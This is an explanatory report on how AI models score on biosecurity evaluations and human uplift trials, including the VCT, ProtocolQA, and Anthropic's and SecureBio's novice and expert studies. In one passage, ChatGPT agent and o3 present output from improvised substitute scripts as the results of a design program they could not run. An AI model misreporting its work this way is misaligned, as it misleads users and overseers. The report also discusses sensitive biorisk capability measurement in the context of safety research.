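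WMDP has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology. Its makers designed it to help researchers develop ways of making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, not to measure practical skill. Ho and Berg thought many of its questions resembled a science quiz. A good score shows that a model has learned textbook material, which a would-be attacker could also read.

LAB-Bench is closer to real work. It tests whether a model could be a useful research assistant, with questions about interpreting figures, handling genetic sequences and planning experiments. But it covers biology in general and builds on published information. For its ProtocolQA section, the question writers took public protocols, inserted errors and asked what had gone wrong. Ho and Berg doubted that these invented errors resemble the ones people make in a laboratory. They also pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct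 protocol.

The VCT avoids both problems, because its questions come from things that went wrong for working virologists, and non-experts could not find the answers online. Ho and Berg said that models beating experts on such a test lent "special credibility" to the claim that the models could help amateurs.

The size of a model's lead over experts depends on the test and the people who took it, as well as on the model. AI Frontiers reports that o1 scored about 87% on WMDP, where experts averaged 60%. On ProtocolQA, o3 scored 78% and experts 79%. On BioLP-bench, another test of laboratory protocols, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34% and experts 38%. In the same month that o3 doubled the experts' score in specialised virology, it only matched them at finding mistakes in ordinary protocols. One possible reason is that experts in general laboratory work have more practice at the ordinary tasks. Another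 is that the VCT's strict scoring and narrow questions lowered the human average.

The VCT has also remained useful for longer than most public multiple-choice tests of biology risk. Ho and Berg found that most of those tests had saturated quickly, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the results no longer separated better models from worse ones. On most of them, models went from below the expert baseline in early 2023 to clearly above it two years later.

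Anthropic's card for Claude 4 also described the VCT as saturated, because the model had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. The best score at the time was o3's 43.8%, which could be the ceiling only if more than half of the questions were faulty, and that seemed implausible after so much review. Later scores of 52% to 59% support their view. A model can outscore experts well before it reaches the highest achievable score, and the VCT could still distinguish between the models of 2026. Anthropic dropped several saturated biology tests from its card for Mythos Preview but kept the VCT.

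Nobody knows exactly what the highest achievable score is. SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer, and either the models or the experts could be wrong. Ho and Berg observed that the problems are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on. As scores rise, more of the remaining "errors" could be disagreements of this kind, and a test marked by experts becomes less able to measure a model that knows more than they do. SecureBio now publishes the results of all its tests on a dashboard, partly to detect when each one saturates.

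Ho and Berg had a larger doubt about benchmarks in general, which nearly always leave out the complications of real work. AI experts disagree about how much this matters, so Ho and Berg remained sceptical of inferring uplift from any test in this format, even the VCT.

### From a test score to a dangerous novice

AI Frontiers drew the boldest conclusion from the results, arguing that the probability of a deliberate release would grow "by orders of magnitude" if chatbots gave hundreds of millions of people the skills of graduates from the top virology programmes. Only a few hundred people had come out of those programmes, it said, and none of them had wanted to start a pandemic. This reasoning depends on multiplying the number of skilled people by the share who might do harm, and it works only if access to a model makes someone skilled, which the VCT did not test. AI Frontiers accepted that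 a freely available model could not yet create and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise.

The answer key is probably not arbitrary, even though trained virologists got nearly four out of five questions wrong in their own field, because the models' answers match it far more often than chance would allow. The more serious worry is that the experts' scores are a low standard for comparison. o3 beat nearly all of the experts and still failed to give a fully correct answer more than half of the time. A novice probably won't notice errors that an expert might catch, which was Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about faulty instructions.

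The experts also had at most half an hour for each question and could not ask a colleague, as SecureBio says virologists do when they get stuck. They would presumably have done better with more time and help from colleagues. These limits weaken the claim that o3 is a better troubleshooter than a virologist in a working laboratory. They matter less for uplift, because a novice does not have expert colleagues to ask either. Uplift depends on whether the model gives a novice good advice that a search would not have found, and the VCT is fairly strong evidence that it does.

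The answer format does not seem to have inflated the models' scores either. According to Ho and Berg, SecureBio's tests showed that models did better on open-ended questions than on the multiple-response version. The open-ended questions are closer to real life, because the model has to think of the possible causes itself instead of choosing from a list of statements. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai says the test is limited because it records one answer to one question and leaves out conversation. Real troubleshooting goes back and forth, so a model can correct a bad first suggestion but can also lead the user further astray.

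The test also leaves out materials, equipment and manual skill. SecureBio says the VCT does not measure how hazardous a model is. Almost a year after the organisation published the test, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) wrote in *SecureBio AI* that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question". Anthropic, whose Claude models went from below the expert baseline to well above it within a year, likewise considered a quiz insufficient without uplift trials.

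Hong and colleagues pointed out a gap between an expert's question and a novice's, which may be the hardest gap to close. In a VCT question, a virologist has already noticed the problem and decided which details matter, which itself takes expertise. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of needing an expert, and that the VCT covers the problems virologists think are most likely to stop someone at that point.

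That reply is plausible, but the VCT cannot confirm it, and giving the test to novices only partly helps. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with access to models scored above the expert average, but experts had written the questions. To find out whether novices can describe their own failures well enough to get useful advice, researchers have to observe them when their laboratory work fails.

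## What did reasoning and web browsing add, and did written protocols improve?

The VCT compared finished models, so its scores cannot show which of their new abilities made them better at laboratory advice. When OpenAI tested the same model on biology questions with and without web browsing, it reported gains from browsing of zero to seven percentage points. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported an equally clean comparison for reasoning or image reading. Written protocols did improve. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models first wrote feasible ones in late 2024. But in July 2025, OpenAI's models still scored below the median PhD scientist at correcting a faulty protocol.

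### OpenAI's tests of laboratory advice

OpenAI gave much the same biology tests to each new model and published the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases.

The test closest to everyday laboratory work is an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about faulty protocols. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes how the company rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions to require short written answers. Each question gives a common published protocol with a serious error, describes what happened when someone followed it, and asks the model how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of wet-lab experience also took the test. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score was 54%.

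Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile rather than as a consensus score. The two are not equivalent, because a consensus score pools the answers of a group, but OpenAI's models scored below 54% in either case.

OpenAI wrote a second, unpublished test with Gryphon Scientific, made up of multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Some questions would require a person to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field, and others could be answered only by someone who had tried the protocol. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, while the experts' most common answer to each question gave a score of 80%. The 17-point difference suggests how much even a good specialist gains from asking colleagues.

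The third test has long-form questions about all five stages from ideation to release. A model grades the answers against a detailed rubric, and OpenAI checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's. Wallace and colleagues put the expert baseline at only about 20%. Scoring above that baseline suggests that a model can assemble the relevant information about as well as an expert, but not that its answers are complete. Deep research, OpenAI's February 2025 browsing model, scored above 20% on every stage in a version without the usual safety training. The released version refused to answer and scored zero.

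OpenAI also tested models on an earlier version of the VCT, a set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions with images, made by SecureBio. The model picks a single answer to each question, which is easier than the all-or-nothing format. The average human score was 40%. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* reports 59% for o1, 18 points more than GPT-4o.

The table follows OpenAI's models through three of these tests. Where OpenAI gave only a range or a comparison, so does the table.

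| Model | Date | Virology with images | Open-ended ProtocolQA | Tacit knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | – | 40% (average) | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 41% | – | 69% |
| o1 | late 2024 | 59% | similar to o3-mini | similar to o3-mini |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 53% | 18–23% | up to 68% |
| Deep research | February 2025 | 55–62% | 27–28% | 68–72% |
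| o3 | April 2025 | above 40% | up to 43%, later revised down | between 63% and 80% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | above 40% | below 42% | between 63% and 80% |

The models improved most on the virology images and hardly at all on tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that o3 was still the best model on the tacit-knowledge test in August 2025, and that no tested model had scored above the experts' consensus. GPT-4o's 69% is not strictly comparable with the later scores, because OpenAI graded its most common answer out of ten attempts. That may matter little, since Wallace and colleagues found this kind of voting did not raise the score of gpt-oss, a later OpenAI model, on the same test.

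OpenAI's language changed faster than these scores. In January 2025, it wrote that its models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats". In February, it wrote that several evaluations indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Over those weeks, the best ProtocolQA score rose from 23% to 28%, or about five questions. OpenAI was partly extrapolating, since it expected capabilities to keep rising quickly and models to cross that threshold "in the near future". A group of outside experts who tried deep research at the time thought it would not fully enable the average novice.

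### Reasoning about rival causes

Troubleshooting often means choosing between explanations that all fit what the user first noticed. For example, yeast might die overnight in one flask but thrive in the one beside it. A model that answers immediately might blame the incubator, because incubators often fail. With time to reason first, it can work out that a faulty incubator would probably have harmed the yeast in both flasks, whereas a contaminant or a badly mixed growth medium could have harmed only one. It can then suggest a check to distinguish the remaining causes, such as looking at a drop of the liquid under a microscope.

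A researcher could measure what reasoning adds by giving one model the same questions with reasoning switched on and off. Claude Opus 4 allows this, and Anthropic tested it in both modes where it could. But Anthropic used the reasoning mode, called extended thinking, for most of its weapons-related evaluations and did not report separate biology scores for the two modes.

The comparison between o1 and GPT-4o is the next best evidence. Reasoning is an obvious explanation for o1's 18-point lead on the virology images, but the models also differ in their training, so some of the lead may have other causes. However, o1 did no better than GPT-4o on tacit knowledge, which would make sense if reasoning helps a model work out a cause from symptoms but cannot supply a fact it never learned.

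Extended reasoning brought no visible jump in Anthropic's results on 33 questions about biological weapons, which fits this explanation. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no extended reasoning, beat experts on 18 questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had it, also beat them on 18, and Claude Opus 4 beat them on 17. Anthropic considered the test unreliable because people graded the answers by hand, so a difference of one question isn't meaningful.

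OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent's behaviour changed partway through SecureBio's testing, which accidentally created something close to an on/off comparison. The agent had been working through long chains of searching, reasoning and running code, but it began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on two sets of ten biology questions fell below o3's. The drop suggests that the long chains had been useful, but it can't separate the effects of searching, extended reasoning and code, because the agent lost all three at once.

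More recent results have the same problem. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Pro did better than its GPT-Rosalind-5.5 model on virology and threat-creation tests. GPT-5.5 Pro uses roughly ten times as much computation to answer, but OpenAI also said it had not specifically trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on those subjects.

### Reading images

Hong and colleagues raised the problem of beginners who do not know how to frame a question. Such a beginner can photograph the dish and ask what went wrong.

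The UK AI Security Institute designed a test around this situation, using problems that a novice would meet while following a protocol, such as recognising bacterial colonies, dealing with contamination and reading an instrument. It worded the questions as a novice might. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three tasks. For a long time, models gave much worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory would have. In mid-2025, they outperformed the experts for the first time.

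This is better evidence about novices than the VCT provides, because the questions can be asked without a virologist's knowledge of what matters. But the institute's staff wrote them, and a real beginner may take a blurred picture of the wrong thing. The result also doesn't show how much a model's ability to read images contributed, because the published scores don't compare its answers to the same problem with the photograph and with only a verbal description.

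Claude Opus 4 scored substantially below the human baseline on FigQA, the part of LAB-Bench that tests interpretation of scientific figures. Users therefore had reason to doubt its reading of a published graph, even while models were overtaking experts on photographs taken in the lab.

### Searching the web

A model that can browse the web can look for the one paper that describes a user's problem, or work out why two papers recommend different conditions. OpenAI published scores for the same model with and without browsing, which it did for no other new ability.

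With browsing, the released version of deep research gained one percentage point on ProtocolQA, two on BioLP-bench and three on WMDP's biology questions. OpenAI reported a four-point gain on the tacit knowledge test, from 68% to 72%. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports a seven-point gain for o3 on the same test and none for o4-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI also thought browsing had helped deep research with the virology images by finding useful background.

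These gains are small partly because of how the tests work. The tacit-knowledge questions were written to have answers that are hard to look up. When an answer is online, browsing can inflate the score because the model may find the solution instead of working it out, a problem OpenAI calls contamination. In a set of college-level hacking challenges, deep research with browsing succeeded in 56.8% of attempts. After OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online, the rate fell to 39%, within the margin of error of the model's score without browsing.

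Contamination also affected the most striking ProtocolQA result. In April 2025, a version of o3 with browsing and without safety training scored 43%, making it the only OpenAI model to pass the median expert's 42%, by about one question. In July, after further work to remove contamination, OpenAI reported a score below the median expert for the same set-up. Wallace and colleagues mention one precaution: blocking browsing models from sites that host laboratory protocols.

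Blocking those sites makes the test fairer but less realistic, since real users would benefit if the model found the right protocol online. SecureBio tested the more realistic case with ten very hard biology questions that require a thorough literature search. For some, the answer appears in only one publication. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. The sample is very small, and the comparison favours the agent because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. On 15 hard VCT questions, which a search cannot easily answer, the agent did no better than o3.

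Browsing probably helps most when the answer exists but is hard to find. Two SecureBio virologists who spent about ten hours with the agent found its citations and links more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. Other experts thought it could cut days of research to minutes. For someone with the time and training to find the same papers, the agent may mostly save time.

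### Carrying a task through many steps

An agent can search a database, run a program on what it finds and use the output in the next step, but mistakes accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a ten-step task only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

The UK AI Security Institute saw this pattern when it asked models to design plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. With web search and biology software, models could retrieve the sequences they needed from online databases, even from high-level instructions. But they struggled to complete the design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. The institute still thought this kind of help could cut the work from weeks to days.

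An agent's success also depends on the software that connects it to its tools. In January 2025, OpenAI tested its models on computer tasks that a laboratory assistant might do. o1 found a particular genome file in 83% of attempts with one set of tools and in 17% with another. A version of o3-mini without safety training placed an online order for DNA in 92% of attempts with a specialised browser and in none without it. A low score on such a task may therefore reflect poor tools. The UK institute measured how much better tools helped with software engineering over several model generations. The benefit was largest in late 2024, when better tools raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The institute published no similar trend for biology.

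By July 2025, agents could do some demanding tasks reliably. When SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to write code that designs DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique, it got a perfect score in nearly every run. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each tested a version without safeguards for three to five hours and rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They found its answers close to an expert's when it retrieved protocols or gave troubleshooting advice. It did worse on tasks that required it to act, where it sometimes stopped early or hit technical faults.

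Test results have since become harder to interpret. SecureBio tested a later model before its release. On a protein-design task that uses specialised biology software, the model matched other leading systems only after SecureBio corrected for refusals, which were so frequent that they limited the analysis.

### Did the written protocols get better?

By January 2025, OpenAI had some evidence that written protocols had improved. It asked 46 biology experts to compare pairs of answers to its long-form questions, one by a model and one by a human expert, and judge which was more accurate, which was easier to understand and which procedure would be easier to carry out in a laboratory. The human answers were drawn from the three best by experts who had used only the internet in OpenAI's GPT-4o evaluations. A version of o3-mini without safety training beat both o1 and the human answers on all three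 measures. However, the judges only read the procedures, and clear, confident writing can make a procedure look easier to follow than it is.

Claude Opus 4's results from May 2025 are harder to interpret. Anthropic tested the model on four sections of LAB-Bench without giving it search or biology software. It reached or exceeded the human baseline on ProtocolQA, DNA sequences and molecular cloning, but fell below it on figure reading.

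Anthropic used the original multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, which produces much higher scores than OpenAI's open-ended version. AI Frontiers reported that o3 and human experts both scored just under 80% on the multiple-choice version. On the open-ended version, o3 scored at most 43% and the median expert scored 42%. The list of options seems to have helped people and models about equally. A novice in a lab has no such list, so the open-ended scores are a better guide to how often a model would identify the fault without answer choices.

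Anthropic also ran two long-form virology tasks, developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and the national security company Signature Science. Each task involved designing genetic sequences and writing laboratory protocols. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as grounds for ruling out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, and a score above 80% as a sign that the model needed them. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task and 72% on the second, compared with 55% and 63.5% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

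Both scores allow five attempts. On the first task, Anthropic reported the best of the five, and on the second it used a measure called pass@5, which counts a success if any of the five attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@5 = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

and a score of 72% corresponds to a *p* of only about 22%. The true rate for a single attempt could be higher, because some parts of the task are easier than others. But the researchers had a marking scheme to tell them which attempt was right, and a novice with five different answers would not.

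The improvement over earlier Claude models also came mainly from sequence design. Total scores rose sharply, but Anthropic attributed little of the gain to the protocols, so these tasks are poor evidence that written laboratory instructions had improved.

The UK institute's evidence is stronger because it tested some protocols in a laboratory. It asked models for detailed instructions for several biology procedures, and other models scored the results out of 10 for feasibility. A score below five meant at least one essential component was missing. After models began to pass that mark in late 2024, the institute tested selected protocols in a wet lab and found them feasible. The institute does not say how many it tested or how it chose them, so the laboratory work supports the scoring method but does not show how often a model's protocol would succeed. It also does not show whether a novice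 could carry out the protocols.

The institute also found that, among people without a scientific background, those who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the result would mean about 54% succeeded with a model, and if 50% had, about 82%. The institute did not give the underlying rates, but even the low end of the interval would be a substantial gain in writing feasible protocols.

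The UK institute's results on troubleshooting seem to conflict with OpenAI's. The institute wrote open-ended questions about common problems in experiments, and biology experts scored 44%. A model first outscored the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 the best systems scored almost 90% higher than the experts, which works out to a little over 80%. Experts did about as well on OpenAI's open-ended ProtocolQA, with a median score of 42%, but no OpenAI model up to July 2025 reliably reached that level.

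The institute's results include models released as late as October 2025, but models had passed experts on its test more than a year earlier, so the newer releases cannot explain that result. The type of problem is a likelier reason, because people have discussed common difficulties many times in papers and forums, while finding an error planted in a particular protocol takes careful checking. Grading may also matter, since both organisations used models to mark the answers, and the institute says it is still working on how to validate such graders. Running the same models, with the same grader, on both sets of questions would be a direct test.

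### What the models still got wrong

The experts who tested ChatGPT agent found some errors that could have set back even a partly experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skill and critical judgement, and worried most about a resourceful, persistent novice. Deloitte's specialists reached a similar view of Claude Opus 4 after three days of testing. They saw substantially more risk in some stages of developing a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

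Complete DNA designs remained difficult for mid-2025 models. In another of Anthropic's tests, every Claude model met some of the requirements for a working set of DNA fragments, but none produced a design that met them all.

Models were also weak on physical technique. For a test called TroubleshootingBench, Wallace and colleagues asked PhD scientists to write down protocols they had used themselves and that could not be found online. The scientists then introduced errors into hands-on steps, such as how to break up a tissue sample. OpenAI kept 52 protocols and had 12 other experts answer a question on each. Its open-weight model gpt-oss did better than rival open models, but Wallace and colleagues judged that models fell far short of experts at debugging protocols. OpenAI was still using the test for GPT-5.5 in 2026.

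A false report of success may be the most troubling error for a beginner, who is unlikely to spot it. SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to generate protein sequences with a specialised design program, but the agent could not install or run it. Instead, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results, as o3 had done after similar failures.

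## How much did the 2025 models help novices with written tasks?

The 2025 models helped novices a great deal with written tasks. In Anthropic's planning trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, access to several models made novices about three and a half times as accurate on hard biology tasks. But every participant in Anthropic's trial made critical errors, and the novices in Zhang's study often did worse than the models did alone.

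### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic gave novices up to two days to act as a hypothetical attacker and draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. They worked in groups of 8 to 10 people. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had either Claude Opus 4 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, without safeguards. Participants could use extended thinking, Claude's research tool and any other software, but received no hints on how to use these tools. Biodefence specialists at Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

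People with only the internet averaged 25%, people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic put the uplift at 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. The participants used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than later versions, so the real gap between the two models may be smaller.

A score of 63% is a share of the marks, not the chance that the plan would work, because a plan can earn most of the marks and still fail if one essential step is wrong. Every participant's plan had critical failures, although Anthropic later reported that people with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer than the internet-only group.

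The ratio of 2.53 is also uncertain. The 38-point gap between the Opus 4 group and the internet-only group is large compared with the 13-point margin that Anthropic gives for each average, but the ratio is sensitive to small errors in the internet-only group's low average. If that group's true average were 20%, the Opus 4 group's score of 63% would be an uplift of 3.15 times, and if it were 30%, the uplift would be 2.1 times.

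### A threshold above 100%

That uncertainty matters because Anthropic judged the result against fixed thresholds. It considered the risk acceptable if uplift was 2.8 times or less, and significantly higher if uplift was five times or more. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but so close to it that Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards.

Ho and Berg noticed that the upper line might have been impossible for any model to cross. Five times the baseline of 25% is 125%, so if scores stop at 100%, even a perfect plan from every participant would have given only a fourfold uplift. They allowed that the scale might go higher, but Anthropic had published neither the range of possible scores nor the rubric.

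Anthropic also stated the upper threshold in another form, as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. The natural reading is a gain of 80 percentage points, which would require a score of 105%. Ho and Berg suggested a different formula. If *p* is the score with the internet alone and *q* is the score with the model,

raw uplift = (*q* − *p*) / *q*

When *q* is five times *p*, this equals exactly 0.8, so the two forms would be the same threshold. Opus 4's raw uplift would be (63 − 25)/63, or about 0.6. The formula explains the 0.8, but reaching it would still require a score of 125%.

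The most likely explanation is that Anthropic took the multiples from its analysis of real attacks. An untrained person's chance of carrying one out may be well under 1%, so a fivefold increase is easy to imagine. Anthropic said it adopted a similar threshold for the written trial to be conservative, because written plans are a weak proxy for real attacks. With a baseline of 25%, that reasoning works only for the lower threshold, a score of 70%. Opus 4 scored seven points below that.

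### Why the result differed from RAND's

RAND's exercise with the models of summer 2023 had found no significant difference between plans written with and without a model. Anthropic described the two designs as similar and attributed the different results to better models. That is probably a large part of the explanation, but the trials differed in other ways. Only RAND's models had safeguards. RAND also gave its teams seven weeks, long enough for people to find by hand much of what a model finds in minutes, so a two-day trial like Anthropic's may show a larger uplift even with the same model.

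Anthropic's own results across successive models are better evidence that the models had improved. Under the updated rubric, the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave an uplift of 1.53 times in the same trial, compared with 2.53 times for Opus 4.

Nobody could check whether other companies' models would have helped novices as much. In a July 2025 comparison of seven AI companies, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. Ho and Berg pointed out that OpenAI's o4-mini was about as capable as Opus 4 in general, but its effect in a trial like Anthropic's was unknown. They also thought developers had an incentive to underreport dangerous abilities, because a bad result means more safeguards and delay. Anthropic reported its finding despite that incentive, which is a reason to take it seriously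 even though the groups were small and the rubric was unpublished.

### A larger study with several models

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio or the data company Scale AI, tested more people on more kinds of work. They also let participants use several models together, since an attacker could check one model's answers against another's. The models included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Participants could request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web. People in the internet-only group had to avoid even the AI summaries that Google places above its search results.

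The 57 novices did eight sets of tasks. Ten people, mostly without scientific training, answered questions from six of the sets over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. Each typically did one of the longer coding and design tasks, either with or without models. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a VCT question to 13 hours for the longest task.

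On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. On a set of questions about practical work with human pathogens, novices went from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31.0%. The largest gain came on a coding task about dividing a gene into fragments, where the average rose from 16.7% to 77.8%.

The comparison with experts makes the novices look better than they should, because they had 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30. But novices with only internet access also had 90 minutes and got about 5% of VCT questions right, so extra time alone did not help much.

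Zhang and colleagues also counted how many statements a participant would have had to add or remove to reach the correct answer. By this measure too, novices with models were closer at every checkpoint on all three sets that used the format. All-or-nothing scoring, which can make a modest advantage look large, therefore does not explain the gains either.

Experts still outscored novices with models on one of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had an expert score. On that set, which covered basic molecular biology techniques, troubleshooting and calculation, experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%. The models scored 49.2% on their own, so they did have the knowledge.

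Models gave no measurable help on the 13-hour task, a virology design problem. Novices averaged 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper describing the method, and they suspect that this removed most of what a model could add. Participants only had to read the right source carefully, not find it. The models had not received the paper, so their advice may also not have matched it.

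If that explanation is right, much of the uplift on written tasks comes from finding and summarizing the relevant literature. Only 15 people did the task, though, and nobody ran it without the paper for comparison. Zhang and colleagues also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, which makes it harder to compare the novices with models working alone, but no harder to compare the novices with each other.

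### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for novices without them. They summarize this as novices with models being 4.16 times more accurate, but accuracy itself rose by less than that.

For a novice who gets 5% of questions right, an odds ratio of 4.16 means accuracy rises to about 18%, roughly 3.5 times as high. At 5% accuracy, the odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.219, and dividing those by one plus the odds (0.219/1.219) gives about 18%. Zhang and colleagues' adjusted figures are similar, a rise from about 5% to a little over 17%. Their confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to a final accuracy of between 12% and 27%.

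The difference between odds and accuracy is fairly small here because the novices started so low, but it becomes large at a higher baseline. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* makes the same mistake with the UK AI Security Institute's odds ratio of 4.7. The article reports that models make a non-expert "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol, which would be roughly true only if hardly anyone succeeded without a model.

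A 3.5-fold rise is still a large effect for a human trial. In absolute terms, it is about 13 more correct answers per hundred, and the novices using the models got more than four in five questions wrong.

### Why the models often did better alone

On most of the task sets, the best model working alone outscored the novices who could consult it. On LAB-Bench, for example, the model alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. The novices could have copied the model's answers, so they must have failed to get or use some of the correct ones.

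Zhang and colleagues think part of the reason may be that novices relied on the models too little. In notes written after each task, 83% of participants described trying to verify a model's answers, and novices who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. Suppose, for example, that a model gets half the questions right and a novice alone gets one in twenty. If the novice follows the model on three questions out of four and overrules it on the rest, without knowing which of its answers are wrong, the novice would score about 39% on average, compared with 50% for following it every time.

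Having several models did not remove the problem, because participants still had to choose between the models' answers. About half expressed uncertainty when comparing them. One participant described Claude and Gemini giving conflicting answers about whether water would work for a certain step, and had to research the question to decide which was right.

Participants also left some of the available help unused, using Deep Research in only 37.5% of the tasks they did with models. When asked what had helped most, they usually named explaining concepts or finding information, and only 12% named error detection. Yet an automated analysis of their notes found a large increase in corrections of major errors and no clear change in how much they researched or explained for themselves. This estimate is rough, but novices may have undervalued the help that improved their scores most.

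Part of the models' lead comes from how Zhang and colleagues made the comparison. They picked the best model after seeing the scores, and a novice could not have known in advance which it would be. On the human pathogens set, novices scored 41.3% and the average model 41.1%, so novices did about as well as someone would expect to score by picking a model at random and copying its answers. The testing software also gave each model the complete question in a standard format, whereas a novice might have asked about only part of it.

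Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, was the clearest exception. Novices with models scored 27.8%, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that back-and-forth between person and model helps on open-ended problems. But the study used only 18 of these questions, and a few participants had found them posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for that set early.

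If under-use is part of the explanation, uplift could grow without better models as people learn to use the ones they have. But trusting a model more is not always wise. When novices with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally confident novices without models. A confident mistake matters more in a laboratory, where it can waste weeks, than on a test, where it loses one mark.

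### How far the study can be trusted

The study had 57 participants, but the ten people in the non-STEM group produced the results for six of the eight sets, including the VCT. Each of them answered many questions, and working both with and without models evened out differences in ability. Still, ten people are a narrow sample of novices, and some participants already had experience testing models or writing prompts.

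Participants also knew whether they had a model, which is unavoidable in this kind of trial. Those without one may have expected to fail and given up sooner. Scale AI paid most of the participants who answered written questions by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, which gave them little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist with a question that seemed hopeless.

The change in the available models matters less, because only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4 and Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect on the results.

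The study's most striking claim about safeguards, that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them, rests on weaker evidence. An automated reader counted the participants whose notes did not mention a problem. The same analysis recorded model refusals in the notes of 22% of participants working without models, who had no model to refuse them, so the coding was probably noisy. The models clearly answered many questions about hazardous biology, but the exact figure of 89.6% deserves little weight.

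The study's participants did no laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues called the models' effect on such work an urgent open question. In the same month, Hong and colleagues reported that models made no significant difference to the main outcome of their laboratory trial.

### Later trials, mostly with trained biologists

After Opus 4, Anthropic focused mostly on a higher threshold, which concerns help for people who already have expertise. Its later trials therefore mostly recruited biologists with doctorates and provide less evidence about novices. In the main trial, participants wrote a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Deloitte's rubric listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably ruin the work.

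| Model | Days allowed | Average critical failures (of 18) | Uplift in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 9.6 | 1.32 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 | 1.82 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.8 | 1.97 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 | – |

The ratios understate the progress between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. People in the later trial had more time, so the internet-only group also did better, and a higher baseline lowers the ratio. Calculated from Anthropic's figures, the gain in average score was about 22 percentage points with Opus 4 and about 33 with Opus 4.5.

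Anthropic also changed its standard for a notable result. For Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the standard was an uplift of more than two times or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. Anthropic called that threshold highly conservative and said it might be revised. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic required an average of fewer than 1.8. The group using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the November standard but was well above the new limit. No participant with any of the models produced a complete protocol. The best two attempts, one with Opus 4.6 and one with Mythos Preview, each had two critical failures.

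Trained biologists did not improve much on the model's work either. When Anthropic had Mythos Preview write the protocol by itself, it averaged 4.0 critical failures over five runs, slightly fewer than biologists averaged when using it. *Section 2* reports average scores of 27% for people with only the internet and 68% for the model alone.

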